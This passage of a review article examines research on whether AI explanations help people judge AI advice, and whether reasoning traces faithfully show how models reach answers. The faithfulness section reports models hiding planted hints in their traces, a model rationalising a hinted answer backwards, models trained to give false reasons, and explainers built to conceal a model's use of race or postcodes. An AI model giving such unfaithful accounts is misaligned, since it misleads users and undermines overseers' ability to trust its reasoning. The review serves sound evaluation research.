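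A separate deep network made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for whatever the network had concluded. The text was therefore an entirely post-hoc explanation, and when the network was wrong, GPT-4V gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to people's accuracy.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
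| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. It still had the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, for a net gain of about 7.7 (13.4 × 10/12 − 21.1 × 2/12).

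Compared with the diagnosis alone, the explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), the senior author Marzyeh Ghassemi attributes the overall improvement to the quality of the AI, since a wrong diagnosis hurt more than a right one helped. But average accuracy counts all errors equally. A missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm usually means an unnecessary appointment, so a patient could reasonably prefer the option that loses less accuracy when the AI is wrong.

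The differences between the four kinds of help are less certain than they look in the table. The extra harm from the written explanation is only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the differences in overall accuracy are not significant.

Xu and colleagues examined how the explanations misled people. GPT-4V rarely invented a symptom and more often applied a real criterion to an ambiguous image. In one case, the network mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a warning sign, and the mole was somewhat asymmetrical, so a lay reader had no obvious reason to object. Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations had the most noticeable advantage over heat maps and similar images among the low-quality ones. Lay people apparently could not tell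 a good written explanation from a poor one. The researchers add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

### Why the physicians seemed harder to mislead

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They had to name the disease in each photograph, in their own words, from 34 possible conditions. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. With help from the AI, which was right in about 79% of cases, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they had.

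Xu and colleagues conclude that medical training protected the physicians. In the Columbia article, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

This is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The accuracy of physicians who are right about one time in nine can't fall much. If a physician replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, the accuracy score stays the same even though the AI has misled the physician. A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

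The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, which at least removes the difference in difficulty. More students than physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only on images where the AI was right. But a student who knows little dermatology may get the other images wrong with or without the AI, so this measure partly reflects knowledge rather than deference.

The finding that physicians gained least from written explanations is also uncertain. They gained 17.7 points with GPT-4V's text, about 8 fewer than with the diagnosis alone. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with no explanation, which is true of these 153 people. But the margin of error for that 8-point difference runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4, so the explanations may have made no difference. Physicians who read the explanations did seem better at knowing when they were right.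 The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 with no AI.

GPT-4V dates from 2023, and the models people consult in late 2026 are far more capable. Better models make fewer mistakes, which favours the written explanation in the arithmetic above, but they may also write more convincing reasons for the mistakes that remain. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

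### Why step-by-step explanations helped radiologists

A study of specialists seems to point the other way. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). A control group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

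Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them notice when GPT-4 was wrong. If so, these radiologists should have rejected more of its wrong diagnoses than the other groups did.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
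|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (top diagnosis) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis, sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

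The step-by-step group rejected far more wrong diagnoses than the group with the list, but it did no better than the group with the short answer. Both of these groups followed wrong diagnoses at most about 30% of the time. The step-by-step group also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation contained errors than when it was sound. Readers checking the reasoning closely would probably have shown the opposite pattern, although the two figures come from different cases.

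Part of the gain came simply from GPT-4 being right more often. Asking a language model to reason step by step tends to improve its answers, and here it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75% to 80%, or from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases. If radiologists accept a right diagnosis about 90% of the time, that one extra right diagnosis could by itself raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage over the short answer.

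Spitzer and colleagues checked for this by looking only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the step-by-step explanation, 89.6% with the short answer and 95.8% with the list, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect. They argue that this check excludes the cases where the advice mattered most. When they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, the step-by-step format still did better than the short answer (p = 0.016). The format may have a small benefit of its own, but the study gives better evidence that more accurate advice makes radiologists more accurate.

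The two medical studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because in both, people with AI help did better mostly by following a system that was usually right. Unlike the lay people, the radiologists could also compare each step with a written case history, and they knew enough to judge the result. Radiologists without any AI were right 77.6% of the time on the cases in Spitzer and colleagues' check.

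Even so, radiologists who had the list of five diagnoses followed GPT-4's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, despite their expertise. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may look complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else. GPT-4 also made seven mistakes in this format, compared with four in the step-by-step version, and some of the extra ones may have been especially convincing.

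### What a reasoning trace adds

Chatbots now often display a reasoning trace, or a summary of one, above the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how this affects people who cannot easily check the answer. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to read an explanation, but in most cases not enough to solve the problem.

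The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full reasoning trace. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, a one-sided argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

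Palod and colleagues' main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% with the answer alone, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided arguments. A drop in this measure is hard to interpret because it can happen when people accept fewer wrong answers or when they accept more right ones.

Other figures in the paper make it possible to separate the two. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were right:

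share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the trace, recall was 76.0% and precision 57.9%, so people accepted 0.760 × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or about 55%, of the wrong answers. The same calculation for the other groups gives this table:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
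| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues also directly report how often people accepted wrong answers. Their figures differ from these by at most 1.3 points, with acceptance at 54% both for the trace and for the answer alone.

The abstract goes beyond the data when it calls traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" and describes the two-sided arguments as the only format that truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and acceptance of wrong ones by 2 at most, so it must have given readers some useful information. The gap between the two rates was as large with the trace as with the two-sided arguments. The one-sided explanation was closer to pure persuasion, but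 it too raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones.

The two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. But each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a difference of six or seven points between two groups could easily be chance. The increase from 61% to 76% is less likely to be chance, though it also needs a larger test.

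People who saw the trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and how helpful they found it was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly, largely because most of those answers were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning sign. People rated the one-sided explanation the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards.

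### When people can check an explanation

Several other recent experiments found that explanations mainly make people more willing to follow an AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied predictions and, for some participants, also wrote an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations made participants follow the AI more often than the prediction alone did, but no style made participants more accurate. Much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated language, seem to have put some readers off.

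In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 218 people rated six job applicants after seeing their CVs and an AI's scores. For three applicants, the researchers set the AI's score 40% too low. People who were given explanations stayed closer to these wrong scores than people who weren't, although the researchers had expected explanations to expose the mismatch between the CV and the score. The explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate.

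*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time. Adding explanations by a language model raised these figures to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations by human experts also helped, but less.

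Overall accuracy in this experiment rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These figures imply that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, so people with explanations did better than the AI alone, which is unusual. The radiologists did worse than GPT-4 would have done alone, and the participants in the apartment study would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to answer it. If the explanation is that a conclusion follows from two statements, the reader can reread them and check. A lay person told that a mole looks asymmetrical cannot tell from this whether it is cancer. A CV falls in between, since readers can check its facts but must still judge how much they matter. The apartment experiments show that people also have to notice that something needs checking.

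Sources can make a factual answer easier to check. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers from a language model. Verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also served as a warning.

### Seeing the system's past results

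A user who cannot check an answer can still learn how often the system has been right. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues compared this feedback with explanations in two experiments with 800 and 711 people (described in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine). Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want to meet again, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Learning whether the AI had been right had a larger effect on how much weight they gave its advice than learning how it made its predictions.

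However, neither kind of information improved their predictions by much, because people often overreacted. Some stopped trusting the AI after a single mistake. Others moved their estimates past the AI's. For example, someone might put the chance of a second date at 25%, see that the AI put it at 50%, and move to 75%. That is a weight of advice of 2, whereas copying the AI's estimate would give a weight of 1.

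Overreaction is especially likely when luck affects the outcome, because a good recommendation can then turn out badly. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues studied this with 609 people who ran an imaginary bread shop. Each day they decided how many loaves to order before they knew the demand, and for 30 rounds most of them could use an AI's recommendation. Only 8.5% of participants made more profit than the AI, so most would have gained by following it more often.

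People given the AI as a black box followed its advice 45% of the time. A step-by-step description of how it worked lowered this to 40%, and adding the reasons for its design lowered it to 36%. Altintas and colleagues concluded from participants' comments that people who understood the method thought they could do the calculation better themselves. The explanations led people to reject good advice, unlike in most of the other experiments, where the problem was that people accepted bad advice because of an explanation.

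Another group saw the AI's running profit next to their own. They reported the most trust in the AI, 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1 for the black-box group, but they followed it only 48% of the time, not significantly more often than the black-box group did. The researchers recruited this group four months after the others, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

Using an AI system gives people less information than also finding out which of its answers were right. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults 15 AI assessments of skin lesions without telling them which were right. Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. A warning that small changes to a photograph could greatly alter the AI's output brought their ratings of individual cases closer to its real performance, but did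 not reliably improve their trust in the system as a whole.

Like Ventura and colleagues' participants, many users rarely find out whether an answer was right. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. For these decisions, someone would have to collect past results and show them to users in a way that makes it easy to tell luck from skill.

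### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price all the apartments before they knew a model would be involved. Those who later saw the model's formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than people in the first two experiments. Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which deciding first reduced over-reliance more than an explanation did. They also cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often.

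Xu and colleagues also tested whether it matters if people see the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own. When physicians saw the diagnosis and GPT-4V's explanation first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. Among lay people, the average increase across formats was 8 points, which could be due to chance. The order didn't affect final accuracy in either group, but the researchers recommend that clinicians make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

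Spillner and colleagues' own experiment had the opposite result. Participants judged 15 students with the help of an AI that was wrong about four of them. People who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's predictions were significantly more likely to accept the wrong ones than people who saw the predictions from the start, and explanations did not change this. The researchers suggest that people who had already put some effort into a case were more open to a second view. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, and no money or real students were at stake, so the result may not hold for other tasks, but it does show that judging first doesn't reliably protect people from an AI's mistakes.

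Showing the AI's answer late can also make it less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came early, but had little effect once doctors had formed a hypothesis. A doctor who sticks to a first impression avoids the AI's mistakes but also misses its good advice. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer therefore makes most sense where people are good at the task and the AI's errors differ from theirs.

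### Arguments on both sides

Two-sided arguments work differently because they give people objections they could not have come up with themselves. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they might solve a problem given more time judged 64% of the answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47% with the answer alone. But right answers come with objections too, and people accepted 68% of right answers when they read both sides, compared with 76% when they read the trace.

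Whether two-sided arguments are better than the trace depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. In this experiment, the two-sided arguments led people to reject about 8 more of every 100 wrong answers than the trace did, but also about 8 more of every 100 right ones. If half the answers are wrong, the two-sided arguments are the better choice whenever accepting a wrong answer does more harm than accepting a right one does good. If the AI were right nine times out of ten and people reacted in the same way, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about nine times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. A missed cancer could easily be that harmful, but a poor film recommendation would not be.

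## Whether a model's explanation shows how it reached its answer

A model's explanation can persuade people, or even help them, without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. To check its accuracy, researchers have to experiment on the model. Most often, they plant a cue that changes the model's answer and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Planting a cue

Suppose a researcher asks a language model which of Earth, Jupiter, Mars and Saturn has the shortest day, and the model correctly picks Jupiter. When the researcher asks again, adding only that a professor of astronomy thinks the answer is Saturn, the model picks Saturn. Its reasoning trace contains an argument that gas giants spin fast and that Saturn, which is less dense than Jupiter, spins slightly faster, but no mention of the professor.

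Only the professor's opinion differed between the two runs, so it probably caused the change, but someone reading the trace would think the model had relied on facts about planets. The researcher repeats the test with 200 questions. If the answer switches to the professor's choice on 60 of them, and the trace mentions the professor in 15 of those 60, the model's score is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. The other 140 questions don't count because the opinion didn't change the answer.

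Some changes of answer may be due to chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers can turn off most of this randomness, or choose questions the model is likely to answer the same way every time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) used the 100 personal stories in which online readers had most clearly judged the writer to be in the wrong, then added a sentence saying that an expert disagreed.

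This kind of test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues (2023). In one version, they gave models sample questions whose right answers were always in the same position on the list. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position for new questions too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

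### Results for reasoning models

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length is not a sign that a trace is complete.

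Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers examined a model's internal activity while it solved a trigonometry problem that came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model's trace appeared to derive 4 step by step, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

More recent results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better. The rate also varied by the kind of hint, from 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key to 53.9% for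 those attributed to a professor and 35.5% for those presented as the model's own previous answer.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he counted acknowledgements more generously. The scoring rule can change the result a great deal. For the professor hints, a Claude model that judged whether the trace depended on the hint gave 53.9%, while a second procedure, which began by accepting any mention of the professor's view, gave 97.3%. The two can differ because a model can mention the professor in its trace, write that it will work the problem out independently, and then give the professor's answer.

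Many people now let AI assistants read their emails and files, which can also contain cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on questions such as whether a county should resettle refugees, with a cue about the user's leanings. Some cues were in the user's message, and others were in material that a software tool retrieved. Some plainly summarized the user's preference, while others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

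In all 15 models, when an answer matched the user's preference, the trace was less likely to record a decision to tailor it if the cue came through a tool rather than in the user's message. The same was true when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Some traces may record no decision to tailor the answer because the model didn't make one. Only about half of all answers matched the user's preference, and a model that ignored the cue would also match it some of the time.

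The best recent evidence on a leading closed model comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI planted cues and had a second model read Astra's reasoning trace to work out whether they had influenced its answer. In a set of health questions where the cue was a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what the company calls "an independent-looking rationale". The influence was harder to detect in Astra's traces than in those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the traces were of similar length. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, which made them a better guide to the cue's influence than Sol's answers were.

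Customers can't easily compare companies on whether their models' explanations are faithful, meaning that they show how the model reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness results but measure faithfulness differently, while Google DeepMind does not report such results systematically in its safety reports. None of the three publishes a comprehensive set of tests.

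### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can omit a hint and still describe part of the model's reasoning correctly. A network does many calculations at once, and any readable account must leave most of them out. They would call such a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful.

To test this, they took traces from three small models that had failed the cue test, replaced each trace with three dots, and had the model answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. Those traces must have contributed to the answer even though they left out the hint.

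They also had the models attempt each question many times. When the hint came from a professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares. Limited space therefore can't explain all the omissions.

The objection is a good reason not to dismiss a whole trace because it fails a cue test, but it is less reassuring to users, who normally read one trace rather than sixteen. If a lender's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode and the explanation mentions only their debts, it doesn't matter much to the applicant whether researchers call the explanation incomplete or unfaithful. Barez and colleagues sensibly expect an explanation to include all the factors that made an important difference, but not every internal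 step.

A trace can also contain steps that had no effect. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. In another example, a model wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Its final answer is right, but following the written steps would not produce it.

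### Using an explanation to predict the model

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a lender's model really refused an applicant because of a missed payment, a reader should be able to predict that it would approve a similar applicant who had not missed one.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Five other language models saw the tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

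gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 33%. The models' gains were between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations contained some true information about how it made decisions. A model's own explanations also predicted its behaviour better than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

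However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose to let the car drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had relied on that principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

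### Models with a known rule

Cue tests and prediction tests are both indirect, because nobody knows all the reasons behind an ordinary model's answer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building models whose rules they knew. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy learned a rule that used one to four of these facts.

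A third of the copies also learned to state their true rule. Another third learned to state a false rule that used entirely different facts, so a copy whose decision depended on whether logging was off might say it decided because tools were enabled. The rest had no training in explaining themselves. Each copy followed its real rule more than 95% of the time.

An AI agent then saw ten of a copy's decisions and tried to predict others. In some runs it also saw the copy's stated reasons, and in others it saw the results of relevance patching, which uses the network's internal calculations to estimate how much each fact contributed to the answer. The table shows how often the agent predicted correctly.

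| What the agent had | Copies trained to give true reasons | Copies trained to give false reasons | Copies with no such training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and stated reasons | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |

True reasons were the most useful information, adding almost nine points to accuracy. False reasons lowered it by about two points, which is within the margin of error. They may have done so little harm because the agent could compare them with ten real decisions, whereas a user often has only one. Relevance patching helped whether the stated reasons were true or false. Several other tools for looking inside the network, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit.

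The researchers trained the models to give false reasons, so *Pando* can't show how often ordinary models do this. It does show that a model can be right nearly every time while giving fluent reasons that have nothing to do with its decisions. A model's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its explanations are faithful.

### Simple stand-ins for complex classifiers

Many models that approve loans or flag fraud are classifiers, which sort cases into categories without producing explanations. Developers often explain them with a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one. As Mayne and colleagues describe them, the well-known methods LIME and SHAP work roughly this way.

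To explain one refusal, a program makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the network's score for each, and looks for a simple formula that gives nearly the same scores. The formula might subtract 12 points for a missed payment and add 3 for each extra year in a job. It can be accurate for similar applicants even if the network is complicated, just as a straight line can closely follow a short stretch of a curve. It may fail badly for applicants who are very different from the one refused.

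A developer can also fit a surrogate to all of a lender's past decisions, but several different surrogates may fit equally well. Suppose a network has refused 200 of 1,000 applicants. One surrogate refuses all 210 applicants from a certain district. The network refused 180 of them, so the surrogate refuses 30 people the network approved and misses 20 it refused. Another surrogate refuses all 190 applicants who have lived at their address for less than two years. The network refused 170 of them, so this surrogate refuses 20 people the network approved and misses 30 it refused. Both surrogates agree with the network on 950 of the 1,000 applicants.

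The postcode surrogate and the address surrogate fit equally well because many people in the district moved there recently. Their accuracy therefore can't show which fact the network used, and a lender that would rather not discuss postcodes can publish the address surrogate. Changing only the postcode on real applications would often show whether the network used it, but a rejected applicant usually can't run that test.

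In an early demonstration of misleading explanations, *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani explained a black-box model for bail decisions. Their explanations closely matched the model's outputs but left out its use of race and gender, which users would have found unacceptable. In a user study, these explanations led people who knew the field to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected.

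### What users get to see

Anyone who runs an open model, such as DeepSeek-R1, can read its full reasoning trace, but the makers of closed models decide how much of the trace users see. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the raw trace and showed a summary written by a model. OpenAI gave user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*. Anthropic showed the full trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but began summarising long traces with Claude 4 a few months later.

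Davies and Bearman think there are two legitimate reasons for withholding traces. Rivals can use them to train their own models, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They propose giving full traces to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Some companies have already shared full traces with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

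Asking a model directly for its reasoning may not help. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested models on 100 items designed to draw out their reasoning. GPT-5 gave the answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of them, while no other model declined on any. The researchers had defined this kind of refusal after reading GPT-5's own responses, which may exaggerate the contrast. There is also sometimes little reasoning to share, as OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra produced empty or nearly empty reasoning traces more often than its predecessor.

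People who see only a model's final answer can miss what influenced it. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint that had changed the answer, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress what they recognised, but final answers are also much shorter than traces and leave out most of the reasoning. A summary of the trace might also leave out the hint, and faithfulness tests on full traces can't show whether it does.

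### Checking an answer without trusting the model

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation misstates how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can compare it with the patient's symptoms and test results to decide whether the diagnosis is sound.

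Mathematical proofs work in the same way. A reader who has checked every step knows that the theorem is true, however the author found it. If a model gives 30 as the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12, the reader can confirm that 25 + 144 = 169, so the long side is 13 and the three sides add up to 30. This calculation is valid even if the model memorised the answer.

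But this check supports only the answer being checked. A model that memorised one perimeter may get the next triangle wrong, even if the calculation it gave for the first was sound. To rely on answers they haven't checked, users need evidence about the model itself, such as its past results on similar questions or an explanation that has passed tests of faithfulness.

A rejected loan applicant has no answer they can check separately from the explanation. If the model gives a sensible reason for the refusal but didn't rely on it, the explanation is of little use to the applicant, because correcting the facts it cites may not change the decision.

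## Opaque AI in workplaces, public disputes and mathematics

Employees who use an AI at work have colleagues whose opinions they respect, other tasks waiting, and a manager who may ask about their mistakes. All of this can affect whether they follow the model, even if they understand it no better than volunteers who judge its answers in an experiment for an hour or so and then go home.

### Staff who preferred the model they couldn't read

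Tapestry, the New York company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, has allocators who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Sending too few loses sales, and sending too many ties up stock that another shop might have sold. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment on these decisions. For half of the decisions, the allocators saw a recommendation from a simple model they could understand, and for the other half they saw one from a machine learning model they couldn't follow.

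According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the simple model took a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. Suppose it gives the latest week a weight of 50%, the week before 30% and the earliest week 20%. If a shop sold 10, 6 and 5 of a handbag in those weeks, latest first, the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.8, so the model recommends about 8 bags. An allocator could not redo the machine learning model's calculation, which looked for patterns in 16 weeks of sales and accounted for promotions and holidays.

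When demand seemed very uncertain, allocators followed the opaque model more often than the simple one, although most earlier research would have predicted the opposite. They also made better decisions with it. The two models performed about equally well in these conditions, so the difference came from how the allocators used the advice. Overruling the simple model led to more shops running out of stock, fewer items sold and less revenue.

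DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees, ten of them decision-makers, to find out why. They propose two causes, the first of which they call overconfident troubleshooting. An allocator who sees the recommendation of 8 bags can trace it to last week's sales of 10, decide that a coach party must have inflated that number, and send 6 instead. The interviews showed that allocators often made up such stories about how the simple model's inputs led to its outputs. Some of the stories may have been true, but the allocators trusted them more than they should have. They could not make up similar stories about the opaque model because they could not trace its recommendations to its inputs.

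The second proposed cause is social proof, the tendency to follow other people when unsure. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine learning model, and this reassured them about recommendations they could not examine.

The experiment can't show how much each cause contributed, because the model that staff could not read was also the one their colleagues had worked on. To separate the two causes, the company would have needed at least two more groups, one with an opaque model built by strangers and one with a readable model that colleagues had helped to build. Brown quotes the researchers as attributing the result to the combination.

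The models also used different information. An allocator who knew that the simple model ignored holidays had good reason to overrule it in December and to expect more from a model that included them. The interviews help explain the allocators' choices, but people do not always know why they followed a piece of advice.

The bread-shop experiment described earlier offers some independent support for the first cause, overconfidence. No colleagues had helped to make the AI, yet people still followed it less often once they knew how it worked. But the drop was modest, so overconfidence may not explain everything that happened at Tapestry.

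This uncertainty matters to any employer considering hiding how its models work. If social proof was the main cause, a company could keep a readable model, involve staff in building it, and lose nothing. Unlike hiding the model, involving staff also lets colleagues test it, and they may find that it is bad.

### Screening ideas with and without written reasons

A team led by Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School tested how a language model's written reasons affect a real selection process. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, let the team use 48 entries to its 2024 challenge on global health equity. The study's 228 evaluators, 72 of whom had ties to MIT Solve, decided which entries were good enough for the next round.

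The team randomly assigned each evaluator to judge entries under two of three conditions: no AI advice, only a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject, or a recommendation with written reasons. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions.

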